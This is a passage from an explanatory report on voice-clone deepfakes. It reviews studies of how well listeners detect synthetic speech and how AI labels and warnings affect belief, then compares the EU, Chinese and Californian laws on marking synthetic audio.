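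Players seem to have become worse at telling fake clips from real ones, as well as more suspicious. In 2021 they called 72.9% of the fakes and 27.3% of the real clips fake, a gap of 46 points. By 2026 the gap was 35 points. Their accuracy on fakes fell, whereas greater suspicion alone would have raised it. The extra suspicion probably kept it from falling further. Newer systems are the likely reason players got worse. Players recognised 74.9% of the clips from older kinds of system as fake, but only 65.4% of those from commercial services and from models that generate speech much as a chatbot generates text.

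The real recordings also changed between the two games. The 2021 game used ASVspoof 2019, whose genuine speech was recorded in a chamber that absorbs echoes. The 2026 game mixed three other collections, which included clips gathered online and speech recorded on all kinds of equipment. Players may have mistaken the sound of a poor microphone for a sign of fakery. Playing the 2021 recordings to today's players would show how much of the drop comes from a change in attitude.

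The players were also volunteers, mostly young, and anonymous, so some may have taken part in both years. They knew they were looking for fakes, which gave them good reason to doubt real clips, so the 64.1% doesn't mean that a third of radio listeners disbelieve the news. Müller works for Resemble AI as well as for a German research institute. Resemble sells both synthetic voices and detectors, so it benefits from evidence that people can't rely on their ears. The anonymised judgments are public, so others can check the analysis.

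Other listeners lean towards calling speech human. Barrington and colleagues paid 300 people to judge short clips, half of them genuine and half cloned with ElevenLabs. Participants were right about 67.4% of the genuine clips and 60.8% of the clones, so they called about 47% of all clips fake. Players in the 2026 game would have called about 54% fake if they had heard equal numbers of each. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* likewise reports that listeners were consistently biased towards calling voice clones human. It is plausible that listeners are growing more doubtful of real speech, but so far most of the evidence comes from one game.

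### Recognising a particular person's clone

Someone who answers a call from a relative usually wants to know whether it is really the relative, not whether a machine made the voice. Barrington and colleagues tested that judgment with another 304 people, who weren't told that some of the voices were synthetic. Each listener heard two clips with different words and decided whether the same person was speaking in both.

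| The two clips | Pairs that the typical listener judged to be one person |
|---|---|
| Two genuine clips of one speaker | 100% |
| A genuine clip and a clone of that speaker | 83% |
| Genuine clips of two people with similar voices | 11% |

The third row shows that listeners could tell similar-sounding people apart, so they weren't simply saying yes to everything when they accepted most clones.

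Knowing the voice may not help listeners much. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (Gohsen, Libera and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 12 earlier listening studies. Five measured accuracy between 60% and 80%, and most of the others found lower figures. In one of the lower-scoring studies, participants heard a clone of a university professor whose voice they knew, and recognised it correctly only 37% of the time. The studies used different speech systems, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to familiarity.

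Longer and less scripted speech seems to make clones easier to recognise. In a follow-up study of 30 listeners by Barrington and colleagues, median accuracy was 76.7% on unscripted clips and 56.7% on scripted ones. They suggest that people on a suspicious call should ask open-ended questions and keep the caller talking. This is easy and probably worth doing, though participants heard recordings rather than speaking to a live clone. Participants mentioned background noise 79 times when explaining their choices, but it had no significant effect on their accuracy.

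Gohsen and colleagues also tested distraction, which most listening experiments leave out. They cloned the voices of four well-known newsreaders and asked 30 people to judge clips while doing a simple memory task. The task did not generally make their judgments worse. In a second experiment, people did significantly better when they watched matching news footage while listening. The sample is small, and a light memory task is very different from the panic of a parent who thinks a child has been kidnapped.

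Practice helps a little. Players in the game by Müller and Choong were right 67.0% of the time in their first five rounds and 71.0% after more than 15, with no further gain beyond about 20. Some of that rise may come from weaker players giving up, since only 136 people were still playing by round 50. Players also learned the correct answer after each round, which doesn't happen on phone calls. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* reports that brief training changed listeners' brain responses to synthetic speech without improving their judgments.

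### Labels and spotting a fake

If people can't hear the difference, a label could supply the missing information. It might change whether listeners recognise a voice as synthetic, whether they believe the message, how much they trust the speaker, and how they treat genuine speech that has no label. These effects don't always occur together. For example, a listener may accept that a recording of a mayor confessing to bribery is fake and still think afterwards that the mayor takes bribes.

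The most direct audio test of recognition used a reassuring label instead of a warning. In *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026) gave 47 Americans 20 clips of more than ten seconds each. Five were genuine, five were fully synthetic and ten mixed both. Listeners marked any stretch that sounded artificial. Half the time, at random, the clip came with the notice "This originates from a verified source". The notice was unrelated to whether the speech was real, so a listener who relied on it would be misled as often as helped.

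The label had no significant effect on accuracy or on how listeners rated the sound. Without the label, listeners marked about 3 percentage points more of the synthetic speech, with a margin of error of about 4 points. They marked only 19% of the synthetic speech overall, so a false "verified" label could still make them miss a noticeable share of what they would otherwise catch. Listeners also spent about 32 seconds less on labelled clips, so the label may have made them less careful.

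Listeners marked only 8.3% of the fully synthetic speech. This isn't comparable to the 71.2% in the game, because the researchers scored every fifth of a second separately. A listener who correctly suspected a clip and put one flag in it would get almost no credit. A listener who marked nothing would have scored 0% on synthetic speech and 100% on genuine speech, close to the actual 8.3% and 96.4%. But listeners rated the fully synthetic clips lowest for quality, so they may have sensed something without marking it. Erscoi and Kinnunen add that their task told people to look for fakes, which may have made the label matter less than in everyday listening.

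Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested explicit warnings on videos in three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 participants. Participants watched a video of someone admitting to wrongdoing. In the first two experiments, a fictional local official, apparently filmed in secret in a bar, boasts about a bribe. In the third, a fictional vegan influencer confesses to eating meat. Some participants first read a specific warning that "this video has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video". In the second experiment, others read a general warning that deepfakes exist.

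Viewers rated how sure they were that the video was a deepfake on a scale from −3 to 3. In the second experiment, the average for the deepfake was 0.27 with no warning, 0.18 with the general warning that fakes exist, and 1.88 with the specific warning that this video was fake. Only the specific warning helped people spot the deepfake, and it worked fairly well.

A warning that called the video a deepfake also worked when the video was genuine. Viewers who saw it gave the video an average of 0.97, compared with −0.18 for those who saw the general warning. A classifier that mislabels a real interview, or a politician who falsely calls it fake, would therefore persuade part of the audience.

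In the second experiment, 28 viewers saw the specific warning and agreed that the deepfake was fake. When explaining why, 12 mentioned the warning and 20 mentioned something in the video, such as a visual flaw. A good voice clone may have no noticeable flaws, so an audio label might have to persuade listeners on its own.

### Labels and believing the message

For audio, the evidence is slight and surprising. In *Voices of Authority?!*, Hebbel-Seeger (2026) played the same AI-generated educational podcast to 60 people, telling some that AI had made it and the others that people had. Those who knew AI had made it felt significantly less need to check the podcast's facts. They also tended to rate the synthetic hosts as more trustworthy and knowledgeable, but that difference could be due to chance.

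The participants were highly educated and comfortable with AI, and Hebbel-Seeger suggests that their good experiences with it made them assume it was competent. A public-service broadcaster's audience might react differently. The experiment also measured how much checking people thought was needed, not whether they believed anything false. Still, it suggests that an "AI-generated" label may not make every listener more careful.

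Clark and Lewandowsky tested belief more directly by asking viewers whether the person in the video was guilty, and why. The table shows the share of viewers in the second experiment who judged the official guilty at least partly because of the video.

| Video | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake confession | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| Genuine confession | 89.7% | 82.1% | 65.8% |

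A control group watched a version with slot-machine noise over the incriminating words, and 10.4% of them judged him guilty on the basis of the video. The specific warning therefore removed about half of the deepfake's influence. Each group had only 34 to 48 people, so any one percentage could be off by 15 points or more, but the pattern held in the other experiments. In the third experiment, the specific warning cut the share who believed the influencer had eaten meat from 87.5% to 56.0%.

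Disbelieving the warning explains only part of the video's remaining influence. In the first experiment, 28 of the 52 viewers who had seen the warning and agreed that the video was fake still judged the official guilty because of what he said in it. The figures were 21 of 47 in the second experiment and 15 of 30 in the third.

The official and the story were invented, so some of these participants may have called the official guilty the way film viewers call a villain guilty, without believing that a crime took place. Clark and Lewandowsky say they can't rule this out, though nothing in the participants' written explanations suggested confusion about it. A test involving a real person's reputation would be more convincing, but it would be hard to run ethically.

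Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, tested the same idea with far more people, 1,250 in each of two experiments. Participants read about a fictional hit-and-run. Most then watched a deepfake of a woman on a podcast who claimed to have seen a local politician at the wheel. A warning that the video was a deepfake, and therefore probably false, lowered their belief in the politician's guilt, but it stayed well above that of a group who had only read the case notes.

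The researchers expected people to discount the fake witness more, and the warning to work better, if she seemed less credible. In the first experiment they gave her either a British or an Indian accent, because earlier research had found that listeners tend to trust foreign accents less. Instead, British participants found the Indian-accented version more reliable and less likely to be fake. Spearing and colleagues suspect that people notice flaws in a synthetic voice more easily when they know the accent well. If so, cloned speech in an unfamiliar accent may fool listeners more often, which matters for call centres that serve customers in several countries.

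In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the witness as either a respected local doctor or a publicity-seeker with fraud convictions. Attacking her reputation reduced belief but didn't strengthen the warning. The warning made more difference when she seemed credible, probably because there was more belief to remove. Together, the warning and the attack only halved the deepfake's effect. Spearing and colleagues don't recommend such attacks, since the person in a deepfake never said the words and may be its victim.

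The researchers' explanation is that people keep believing the fake because a warning removes a claim without replacing it. In a hit-and-run, for example, rejecting a fake witness's account leaves no culprit, so people fall back on the only name they have. A fake recording of a mayor might lose more of its influence if the label came with an account of what the mayor actually said that day, which a newsroom can supply but a software label can't.

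Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, showed 7,579 Americans social media posts with misleading AI-generated images. Every label reduced belief in the posts' claims, but the size of the reduction depended on the label's wording.

| Label | Experiment | Fall in belief, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | First | 0.14 |
| False | First | 0.23 |
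| Manipulated | First | 0.27 |
| Misleading and altered | Second | 0.28 |
| Misleading and AI-generated | Second | 0.34 |

A fall of 0.14 standard deviations is small. It would move an average person to about the 44th percentile of those who saw no label, and a fall of 0.34 would move them to about the 37th. The "AI-generated" label described how the image was made, but readers had to guess whether that made the claim false. Participants thought it was the better label for explaining an image's origin, but it had no significant effect on whether they meant to share, like or comment on the post.

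These were deliberately misleading images, and each participant saw just one. Some commented that they had missed the label at first because it was a small banner below the picture. A spoken notice at the start of an audio clip would be harder to miss, but sharing only the middle of the clip would remove it.

In text chat, a plain AI label had no measurable effect on how much a chatbot persuaded people. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without any label and by 13.1 points with a prominent "AI-generated" notice. When the notice also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including an instruction to hide that it was trying to persuade, support rose by only 6.3 points.

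The plain label failed partly because at least 98% of participants in every group already knew they were talking to a chatbot, with or without a label. Listeners to a good voice clone often don't know the voice is synthetic, so an audio label would be more informative. Once they do know, the chat result suggests that naming the caller's purpose would help more than repeating that the voice is synthetic. An announcement such as "this is an automated voice selling insurance" would be closer to the notice that worked. But Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested the purpose, the method and the concealment order together, so it isn't clear which of them mattered. A dishonest caller would also lie about all three.

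### Labels and trusting the speaker

Two audio experiments measured how people feel about a labelled voice or how they treat the agent behind it, and their results seem to conflict. In *The label effect in speech perception*, Kipp, Hanenberg and colleagues asked 200 people to rate short excerpts from novels, some read aloud by people and the rest generated by ElevenLabs software. Each excerpt was labelled "human" or "AI-generated", and some of the labels were deliberately wrong.

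In one experiment, listeners preferred the human voices, and they also preferred voices labelled "human", whether or not the label was correct. A synthetic voice labelled "human" got better ratings than a human voice labelled "AI-generated". Older listeners were less affected by the labels, and experience with AI voices or a career in communication made no difference. The experiment used few voices, and listeners rated them without interacting with them.

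That result gives actors and audiobook narrators reason to fear a classifier's false alarm, because a wrong "AI" label would make their real voices sound worse to the audience. The result also gives fraudsters a motive to forge a "human" label, for example by re-recording a clone.

*Digital Lyrebirds* measured trust with an investment game, in which participants decided how far to trust an automated voice agent with their money. They trusted the agent significantly more when it spoke in a clone of their own voice, and telling them that it was an AI did not measurably weaken this effect. The effect was stronger when the audio was clearer, and the paper attributes it partly to perceived similarity.

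The two results are compatible. Kipp and colleagues found that an "AI-generated" label makes a voice less appealing, while the investment experiments tested only whether disclosure cancels the extra trust listeners place in a familiar voice. Disclosure could lower trust in every synthetic partner by the same amount and leave that extra trust intact. However, the experiments used the listener's own voice, and hearing a child's or a manager's voice is a different experience. If the finding carries over, labeling a cloned voice as AI-generated would still leave the caller with much of the advantage of sounding like someone the listener knows.

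The text-chat experiment found a similar pattern. The plain AI label made no meaningful difference to how warmly people felt towards the chatbot or how manipulative they found it. The notice about the chatbot's purpose made people rate it about 5 points colder on a 100-point scale and want stronger penalties for the campaign behind it.

### Labels and speech without a label

Labeling some recordings may change how people treat the rest. People may take a missing label as a sign that a recording is genuine, or frequent warnings may make them doubt every recording. None of the labeling experiments on audio measured either effect, so the evidence comes from pictures and video.

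*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of image labels, found that when some AI-generated images were labelled, participants more often believed misleading claims shown with human-made images. They were also less likely to believe true claims shown with labelled AI images. Participants seem to have treated the label as a sign that the claim was false, although it only indicated how the image was made.

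Many voice clones used for fraud will never carry a label, because their generators add no watermark or because somebody has removed it. If listeners get used to hearing a notice on synthetic speech, they could find a clone without one more believable, and a human impressionist too. Wittenberg and colleagues raise the same concern about labeling only some of the AI-generated material online, but their experiments couldn't test it because each person saw only one post.

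In Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment, the general warning didn't make viewers more likely to think that the genuine confession was a deepfake, but it lowered their rating of the official's guilt from 2.18 to 1.49 on the scale from −3 to 3. Clark and Lewandowsky therefore advise against general warnings. Specific warnings had a smaller spillover in the study by Spearing and colleagues, where people who had read that the video was fake also trusted the separate voiceover less.

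General doubt about recordings mainly helps people who want to explain away a genuine one. The more people hear about deepfakes, the easier it becomes to dismiss real evidence as fake, an effect researchers call the liar's dividend. A mayor recorded taking a bribe could benefit from a well-meant public campaign that teaches everyone to distrust recordings. Müller and Choong make a similar point and want media-literacy campaigns to address excessive doubt as well as detection.

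These experiments suggest that a notice should refer to one recording and appear only when there are good grounds for it. That standard is hard for automatic labels to meet. In the earlier example of a call centre whose detector wrongly flags 5% of genuine calls, 529 out of 530 labels would be wrong, and each would lead the listener to distrust real people or ignore the label.

### Warnings during live calls

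No published experiment seems to have tested telling people during a live call, on screen or aloud, that the caller's voice is a clone. A few have tested something similar.

The best of these studies tested warnings about scams in general. For *(Blind) Users Really Do Heed Aural Telephone Scam Warnings*, Sharevski, Evans and colleagues (2024) recruited 36 blind and 36 sighted Americans for an interview about unwanted communication. The day before the interview, they made an unannounced call to each participant and played a recorded scam message. It either offered lower interest rates or threatened legal action over a Social Security number, and asked the listener to press one. Some calls began with a synthetic voice saying "This call is likely a scam", and some of those warnings added a reason, such as that banks never put customers under time pressure by phone.

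Only two people pressed 1, and both had heard the longer warning. One had trouble with a screen reader, and the other did it on purpose to waste the scammer's time. Sharevski and colleagues conclude that the warnings work. But none of the 24 people who heard no warning pressed 1, so the experiment couldn't show that warnings reduced compliance. In the interest-rate version, 20 of the 36 calls went to voicemail. A study would need about 900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in compliance from 5% to 2.5%. This one had six people for each combination of eyesight, warning and scam.

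The interviews were more informative than the button presses. Several people who listened and hung up said they did so because of the warning, and participants liked the longer warning because it told them what kind of trick to expect. In the pilot study, people objected to a version that asked them to press a key, because they might mistake the warning for part of the scam. Any spoken label has this problem, since a fraudster can also play a reassuring message. Participants worried most about the lack of control and transparency in software that would have to listen to their calls.

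Sharevski and colleagues also describe earlier tests of notices on the phone's screen. A green "Verified Number" mark made people more willing to trust a call but didn't help them work out what the caller wanted, so a scammer with a properly verified number could exploit that trust. Signed caller ID has the same weakness when phones display it. In another test, people became more cautious when they were told how accurate a scam warning was. Blind participants found this confusing when the phone flagged a number they recognised.

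*SCRIPTMIND* (2026) uses a simulated scam call to study alerts based on what the caller says. Three groups see a staged conversation with a false prosecutor's office, one without alerts and two with different kinds of alerts, and the researchers measure whether people want to end the call. These alerts don't depend on whether the voice is synthetic, so they could also catch a human fraudster. They would miss a cloned voice whose words sound innocent, such as a cloned manager who only asks for a colleague's phone number.

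Sales calls are the closest example of a real label on a live AI voice. In a 2019 experiment by Luo and colleagues, some customers on outbound sales calls learned at the start that they were talking to a machine. *Selling in the Wild* (2026), which studies an AI sales agent on websites, cites the experiment as evidence that early disclosure reduces purchases. People seem to act on a spoken disclosure when it comes before the request for money. It is less clear what they were reacting to, because a customer can turn down a machine without thinking that it is lying. The caller also disclosed this voluntarily, which a fraudster would not do, so a warning against fraud would have to come from the phone or the phone company.

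A proper test of labels could use the setup from *Hello, It's Me* (2021), in which participants joined what they thought was an ordinary Zoom interview with two researchers, one of whom spoke entirely through fake samples of their own voice. Nobody had told the participants that the study was about synthetic speech, which removes the suspicion that affects almost every listening experiment. Showing half of the participants a label partway through, sometimes when both voices were real, would measure how it changes their response to a cloned voice and how a false alarm changes their response to an honest caller. The test should also include a request that participants could refuse, which would be harder to add, because the outcome that matters in a fraudulent call is whether the person sends money.

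## Marking and labelling laws in the EU, China and California

The few experiments on labelled audio have had mixed results, but the European Union, China and California now require companies to mark synthetic speech. Each law distinguishes a hidden mark, which software reads, from a label that people can hear or see. The laws differ mainly in who has to act. The EU divides the duties between the company that supplies an AI system and the person who publishes its output. China also places duties on the platforms that carry the output. California will extend its duties to platforms in 2027 and to makers of phones and voice recorders in 2028.

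### Article 50 of the EU's AI Act

The EU's rules are in Article 50 of its AI Act. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain them with examples, though only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively.

A provider is a company that puts an AI system on the market under its own name. If the system generates speech, the provider must mark that speech in a form that software can read and give people a way to detect the mark. A deployer is anyone who uses the system professionally. A deployer who publishes a deepfake must tell the audience that AI made or altered it, no later than when they first hear it, and the provider's hidden mark doesn't meet this duty.

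The Commission gives several examples of how the rules apply to speech. A newspaper creates a deepfake if it clones its podcast presenters and has the clones discuss the news. A cloned voice for a fictional character in an audiobook is not a deepfake, as long as nobody is misled about who the narrator is. Removing noise from a recording without changing the words requires neither marking nor labelling. Providers don't have to mark a synthetic voice that a disabled person uses to communicate, because it doesn't change the meaning of what they say. The Act refers to "existing persons", but the Commission includes people who could plausibly exist, so a realistic voice that belongs to nobody may also count as a deepfake.

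Article 50 also requires providers of AI systems that talk to people, including those that make or answer phone calls, to design them to say they are AI by the start of the conversation. The European Commission suggests a spoken sentence such as "This is an AI-powered assistant", and considers neither a tone nor a hidden watermark sufficient on its own. It expects reminders during riskier conversations, such as those about financial advice. An AI agent must also disclose whom it is acting for. This last requirement may be more useful than the AI disclosure, because in the chatbot experiment described earlier, a notice about the speaker's purpose reduced persuasion while a plain AI label did not.

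The Article 50 duties began to apply on August 2, 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation, gave some providers more time to add hidden marks. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the regulation was published on July 24, nine days before the duties began. Providers whose systems were already on the market by August 2 had until December 2, 2026 to mark their output, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). The Commission had proposed a grace period until February 2, 2027, according to CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*, but lawmakers shortened it from six months to four. They did not extend the deadline for telling people about deepfakes or AI callers.

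Most established voice services therefore came under the marking duty only at the start of December 2026, and it is too early to judge how strictly regulators will enforce it. The maximum fine is the higher of €15 million and 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or the lower of the two for small and medium-sized companies. National authorities do most of the enforcement, and anyone affected by a breach can complain to them. Speech generated before August 2, 2026 needs no mark or label.

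### The EU's Code of Practice

Article 50 doesn't name a marking technology. The voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), which independent experts published in June 2026, sets out what a company should do to comply. The Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, approved the code in July (Faegre Drinker, *Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate*, 2026). Companies that don't sign it have to show in some other way that they meet the law, and can expect more questions from regulators.

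The experts concluded that no single technique currently meets the law's requirements for audio. A signatory therefore has to use both signed, time-stamped metadata, similar to a Content Credential, and an inaudible watermark. Fingerprints and logs of generated clips are optional. Classifiers are also optional because the experts did not consider them mature enough.

Signatories must offer a free detector, and its results must show which method found the mark. The second requirement matters for tools like ElevenLabs', which combines a watermark detector with a classifier. By February 2, 2027, signatories must also make their watermark detectors work together. They can agree on a common way to send a clip to the right detector, add a public "signpost" to the audio identifying which detector to use, or build a shared detector. If this works, someone with a suspicious voicemail won't have to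 try each signatory's checking page.

The written robustness requirements are demanding. Bontcheva and colleagues list compression, added noise, filters, voice enhancement, pitch and speed changes, and re-recording from a loudspeaker. Signatories must also test their marks against deliberate removal and copying. Some of the listed changes, including re-recording, defeated most public watermarks in independent tests.

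However, the Code sets no pass mark. Signatories must meet the requirement only as far as is technically feasible and in line with the state of the art, and they run their own tests until recognised benchmarks exist. A company whose watermark is destroyed by a pitch change could probably still comply if nothing better were available. The list is still useful because a regulator can ask for the results of a re-recording test that a company might otherwise never have run.

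A publisher of deepfake audio has to open it with a short spoken disclaimer, in the language of the clip or in English. Where appropriate, the publisher has to repeat the disclaimer at regular intervals, because people share excerpts and join broadcasts late. If the listener has a screen, as in many cars, an "AI" icon should appear there too. A publisher may use a distinctive sound instead of words if the publisher also teaches the public what the sound means. The Commission's AI Office tested its icons on people in several EU countries and found that adding a word such as "modified" made them clearer. There is no audio-only version of the icon yet.

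The best public evidence of take-up is a list of signatories. The European Commission (2026) counted about 190 at the end of July and 266 by November 18. Of these, 103 had signed the part for providers and 219 the part for deployers. Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Resemble AI had signed as providers. ElevenLabs was not on the list, though it has its own watermark and can comply by other means. About half of the July signatories were small, recent companies. Signing is a promise, and the list does not show how much synthetic speech carries a readable mark.

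### China's labelling measures

Videos using a cloned voice of Lei Jun, founder of the phone maker Xiaomi, were part of the background to China's labelling rules. Geopolitechs' *China's new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content* describes how the videos, which had more than 120 million views, made him appear to swear and complain about traffic jams and holiday schedules. Lei told the 2025 National People's Congress that imitating faces and voices with AI had become a major kind of illegal infringement.

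The Cyberspace Administration of China and three other regulators issued the labelling measures in March 2025, and they took effect that September alongside a mandatory national standard (CMS). Unlike the EU, China requires the company that generates the speech to add the label that people hear. Loeb & Loeb's *China's AI Labeling Measures and Mandatory National Standards Take Effect September 1* (2025) reports that the standard allows the label to convey "AI" through a voice or a rhythm. A rhythm can be shorter than a spoken sentence, but listeners have to know what it means.

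A company that lets users download a clip must include the audible label in the file and a hidden identifier in its metadata, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Like a C2PA manifest, the identifier is easily lost when someone converts the file, so keeping it depends heavily on how platforms handle the file. Platforms must check for labels, show them to users and preserve them, according to AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. People who post synthetic content must declare it, and the rules ban tampering with labels.

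The measures don't set their own fines. Loeb & Loeb explain that the authorities for the internet, telecommunications, public security and broadcasting punish violations under existing laws, so the penalty depends on which law applies.

Caixin Global's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025) reports that China's labelling rules followed a three-month campaign against AI misuse that began in April 2025. Large companies including DeepSeek, SenseTime, Douyin and Xiaohongshu responded with watermarks, disclaimers or detection tools. Zhipu AI's chatbot displays an "AI-generated" notice and adds a disclaimer to copied text. These examples do not show whether voice clips keep their labels as they spread.

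### California's AI Transparency Act

The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* covers images, video and audio but not text, and applies to generators with more than a million monthly users. Duties for these generators took effect on August 2, 2026 instead of January 1 because of an October 2025 amendment. According to National Law Review, the delay was meant to match the EU's timetable.

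The Act requires a generator to put a hidden disclosure in the speech it produces, with the name of the company and the name and version of the system. Mayer Brown (2025) reports that the disclosure must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", as far as that is technically feasible. The EU's Code has the same qualification, though its wording sounds less strict. The generator must also offer users the option of a disclosure that people can perceive. Users don't have to choose it, so a clip can comply with the Act without an audible label.

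The 2025 amendment, known as AB 853, adds three groups of companies:

1. From January 1, 2027, large platforms must check whether the content they distribute carries provenance data in a widely adopted format, and must show users what they find. This covers social media, file-sharing and mass-messaging services and search engines with more than two million monthly users.
2. From the same date, a site that offers AI systems for download must not knowingly provide one that lacks the required disclosures (LexBlog).
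3. From January 1, 2028, makers of recording devices must build provenance marks into new models. The rule covers phones, cameras and voice recorders.

The third duty has no counterpart in the EU or Chinese rules. Digital Policy Alert's *California AI Transparency Act including design requirements for capture-device manufacturers* reports that the device must by default embed the maker's name, the model, and the date and time of the recording. None of the phones and cameras described earlier signs an ordinary voice memo, so the rule could do more to help identify genuine speech than the industry's voluntary measures have. However, if someone played a cloned voice aloud and recorded it on such a device, the recording would still carry a mark with the correct device and time.

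The penalty is $5,000 per violation, according to AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* (2025). Its effect on a large company depends on what counts as one violation. If every unmarked clip counted, 10,000 clips would cost $50 million, but a single $5,000 penalty for an unmarked product would hardly matter.

| | EU | China | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company that generates the speech | Hidden marks and a detector | Audible label and hidden metadata | Hidden disclosure, plus an optional one that people can perceive |
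| Platform that carries it | No duty under Article 50, which leaves labels to deployers | Must check for, show and preserve labels | Must find and show provenance data from 2027 |
| Person who publishes it | Must label deepfakes, if acting professionally | Must declare synthetic content | No duty |
| Maker of recording devices | No duty | No duty | Must mark recordings by default from 2028 |
| Penalty | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | Set by other laws | $5,000 per violation |
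| In force | August 2026, or December 2026 for marks from older systems | September 2025 | August 2026 for generators |

### Objections and the regulators' answers

Companies have complained less about the principle than about how to carry it out, including how little time they had. In notes to a March 2026 draft of the Code (European Commission, 2026), the drafters acknowledged the tight schedule and fast-moving technology, so they split the labelling work into two steps, with a simple, free EU label first and further development later. The Omnibus gave companies more time for hidden marks. Tech Policy Press' *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* finds the final Code much more detailed than the first draft, but notes that several parts still need clarification.

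Security is a harder objection to answer, because attackers can use a public detector to test their methods. Bontcheva and colleagues still want detectors to be public, and encourage companies to protect them with measures such as limits on repeated queries. But journalists, fact-checkers and researchers must have free access with no limit on volume, so companies will have to verify who is asking. An attacker who gets into a newsroom's account could test a mark as often as they like.

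The European Commission responds to privacy warnings like those from WITNESS by saying that marking concerns how content was made, not who made it, and that companies shouldn't process information about the creator to mark it. The Code tells companies to keep privacy-sensitive details out of provenance metadata unless they are strictly necessary or a user asks for them.

California's rule for recording devices leaves whistleblowers at more risk, because the marks include the device's model and the exact time and will be on by default. The law lets users leave the marks out, but a whistleblower would have to know about the setting before recording. Supporters see the default as the main benefit. Consumer Reports' *California Governor signs key artificial intelligence transparency bill into law* welcomes the provenance marks the law would put on authentic content.

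Cost matters most to small companies. The EU lets regulators take cost into account, and signatories with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who use an expensive detector very heavily.

### Speech that the laws don't reach

The fake Biden robocall shows how each law would work against someone determined to deceive. Under today's EU rules, ElevenLabs would have had to mark the clone. As a professional user of AI, Kramer would probably have had to open the message with a spoken notice. Lingo and the other phone companies would have had no duty, because the AI Act doesn't count companies as deployers if they only transmit other people's content. California's act would have required ElevenLabs to include a hidden disclosure, but not an audible one.

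Only the Chinese approach would have put an audible label in the file without Kramer's cooperation. But a spoken label at the start is easy to cut, and Voice Broadcasting edited the recording before the calls. Kramer had already ignored the rules on caller ID and artificial voices, so another labelling duty would probably not have deterred him. The duty on ElevenLabs would have been more useful, because it could have helped the robocall company or an investigator identify the clone.

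Private users have even fewer obligations in the EU. The European Commission exempts people who make deepfakes for purely personal reasons from labelling them, even if they post them on social media. For example, a teenager who clones a classmate's voice has no labelling duty under the AI Act, although other laws may apply and the voice service must still mark the clip. The Commission treats any activity that regularly brings in money as professional. Taken literally, this means that people who regularly make money from voice-cloning scams must disclose to their victims that the voice is synthetic.

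Open models are harder to cover than hosted services. An open-source licence doesn't exempt a complete AI system from Article 50, but a developer who releases only a component such as a model has no marking duty, though the European Commission encourages them to build in marks. Under the Code, developers of open systems must mark their output, but to stop others from removing metadata marks, they need only include a warning in the documentation.

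California goes further by regulating download sites, so speech systems that don't mark their output could become harder to find from 2027. The rule applies only to sites that knowingly offer such systems to Californians, and it can't affect copies people already have.

Live calls also fall largely outside the laws. An AI agent that phones someone in the EU must identify itself as AI, but most callers are people, and none of the three laws requires a mark on their voices. Even synthetic speech may go unmarked in the EU if nobody records it, marking isn't technically feasible and listeners know that it is AI. The Commission's examples are video games and virtual reality, but a call from an AI agent that identifies itself could also qualify. The exemption wouldn't cover a fraudster imitating a relative, but a watermark in such a call would help only if software on the line checked for it, and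 none of the laws requires phone companies to run such software.

### Marked clones and trust in unmarked speech

In the Code of Practice on marking and labelling, Bontcheva and colleagues write that disclosure informs people about a recording's artificial origin and is not meant to indicate whether they can trust it. The Commission was less cautious when it published the Code, saying "Transparency is how we protect trust" in a statement reproduced in *European Commission published the final Code of Practice on marking and labelling* (2026), on the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World.

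A law that requires synthetic speech to be marked doesn't make unmarked recordings trustworthy, because fraudsters may not comply. Suppose that of 1,000 recordings, 900 are human, 95 are honest synthetic speech, such as audiobooks and customer-service messages, and five are clones meant to deceive. If every honest company marks its clips and no fraudster does, 905 recordings remain unmarked. The chance that an unmarked recording is synthetic falls from 10% to 0.6%. But the chance that it is a deceptive clone rises slightly, from 0.50% to 0.55%, because the same five clones are now among fewer unmarked recordings.

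Marking reduces that risk only if deceivers use tools that mark their output. If two of the five clones came from compliant services and kept their marks, the risk would fall to 0.33%. That could well happen with careless impostors, since the fake Biden message came from a commercial service. Organised fraudsters can choose an open model or remove the mark, so even perfect compliance by honest companies would do almost nothing about the recordings that matter most.

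Listeners could be worse off if they were reassured by a missing label, as participants in the image-label study seemed to be. The laws create more opportunities for this with speech, because people will hear more and more labels on harmless recordings.

Marking genuine speech, as California plans, is a better way to build trust in it, because the mark gives listeners a reason to believe a recording beyond the absence of an AI warning. But the change will take years, because the rule covers only devices first produced for sale from 2028. In 2030, a genuine recording of a mayor taking a bribe could still have no mark because it was made on an old phone.

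## Published plans for using the methods together

The EU's Code of Practice requires its signatories to put both signed metadata and a watermark on synthetic audio. C2PA has a broader scheme that covers any file, real or synthetic. If a file loses its signed manifest, a watermark or fingerprint leads back to it. Phone calls have no comparable scheme, and people today have to rely mostly on advice.

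### How software finds a lost manifest

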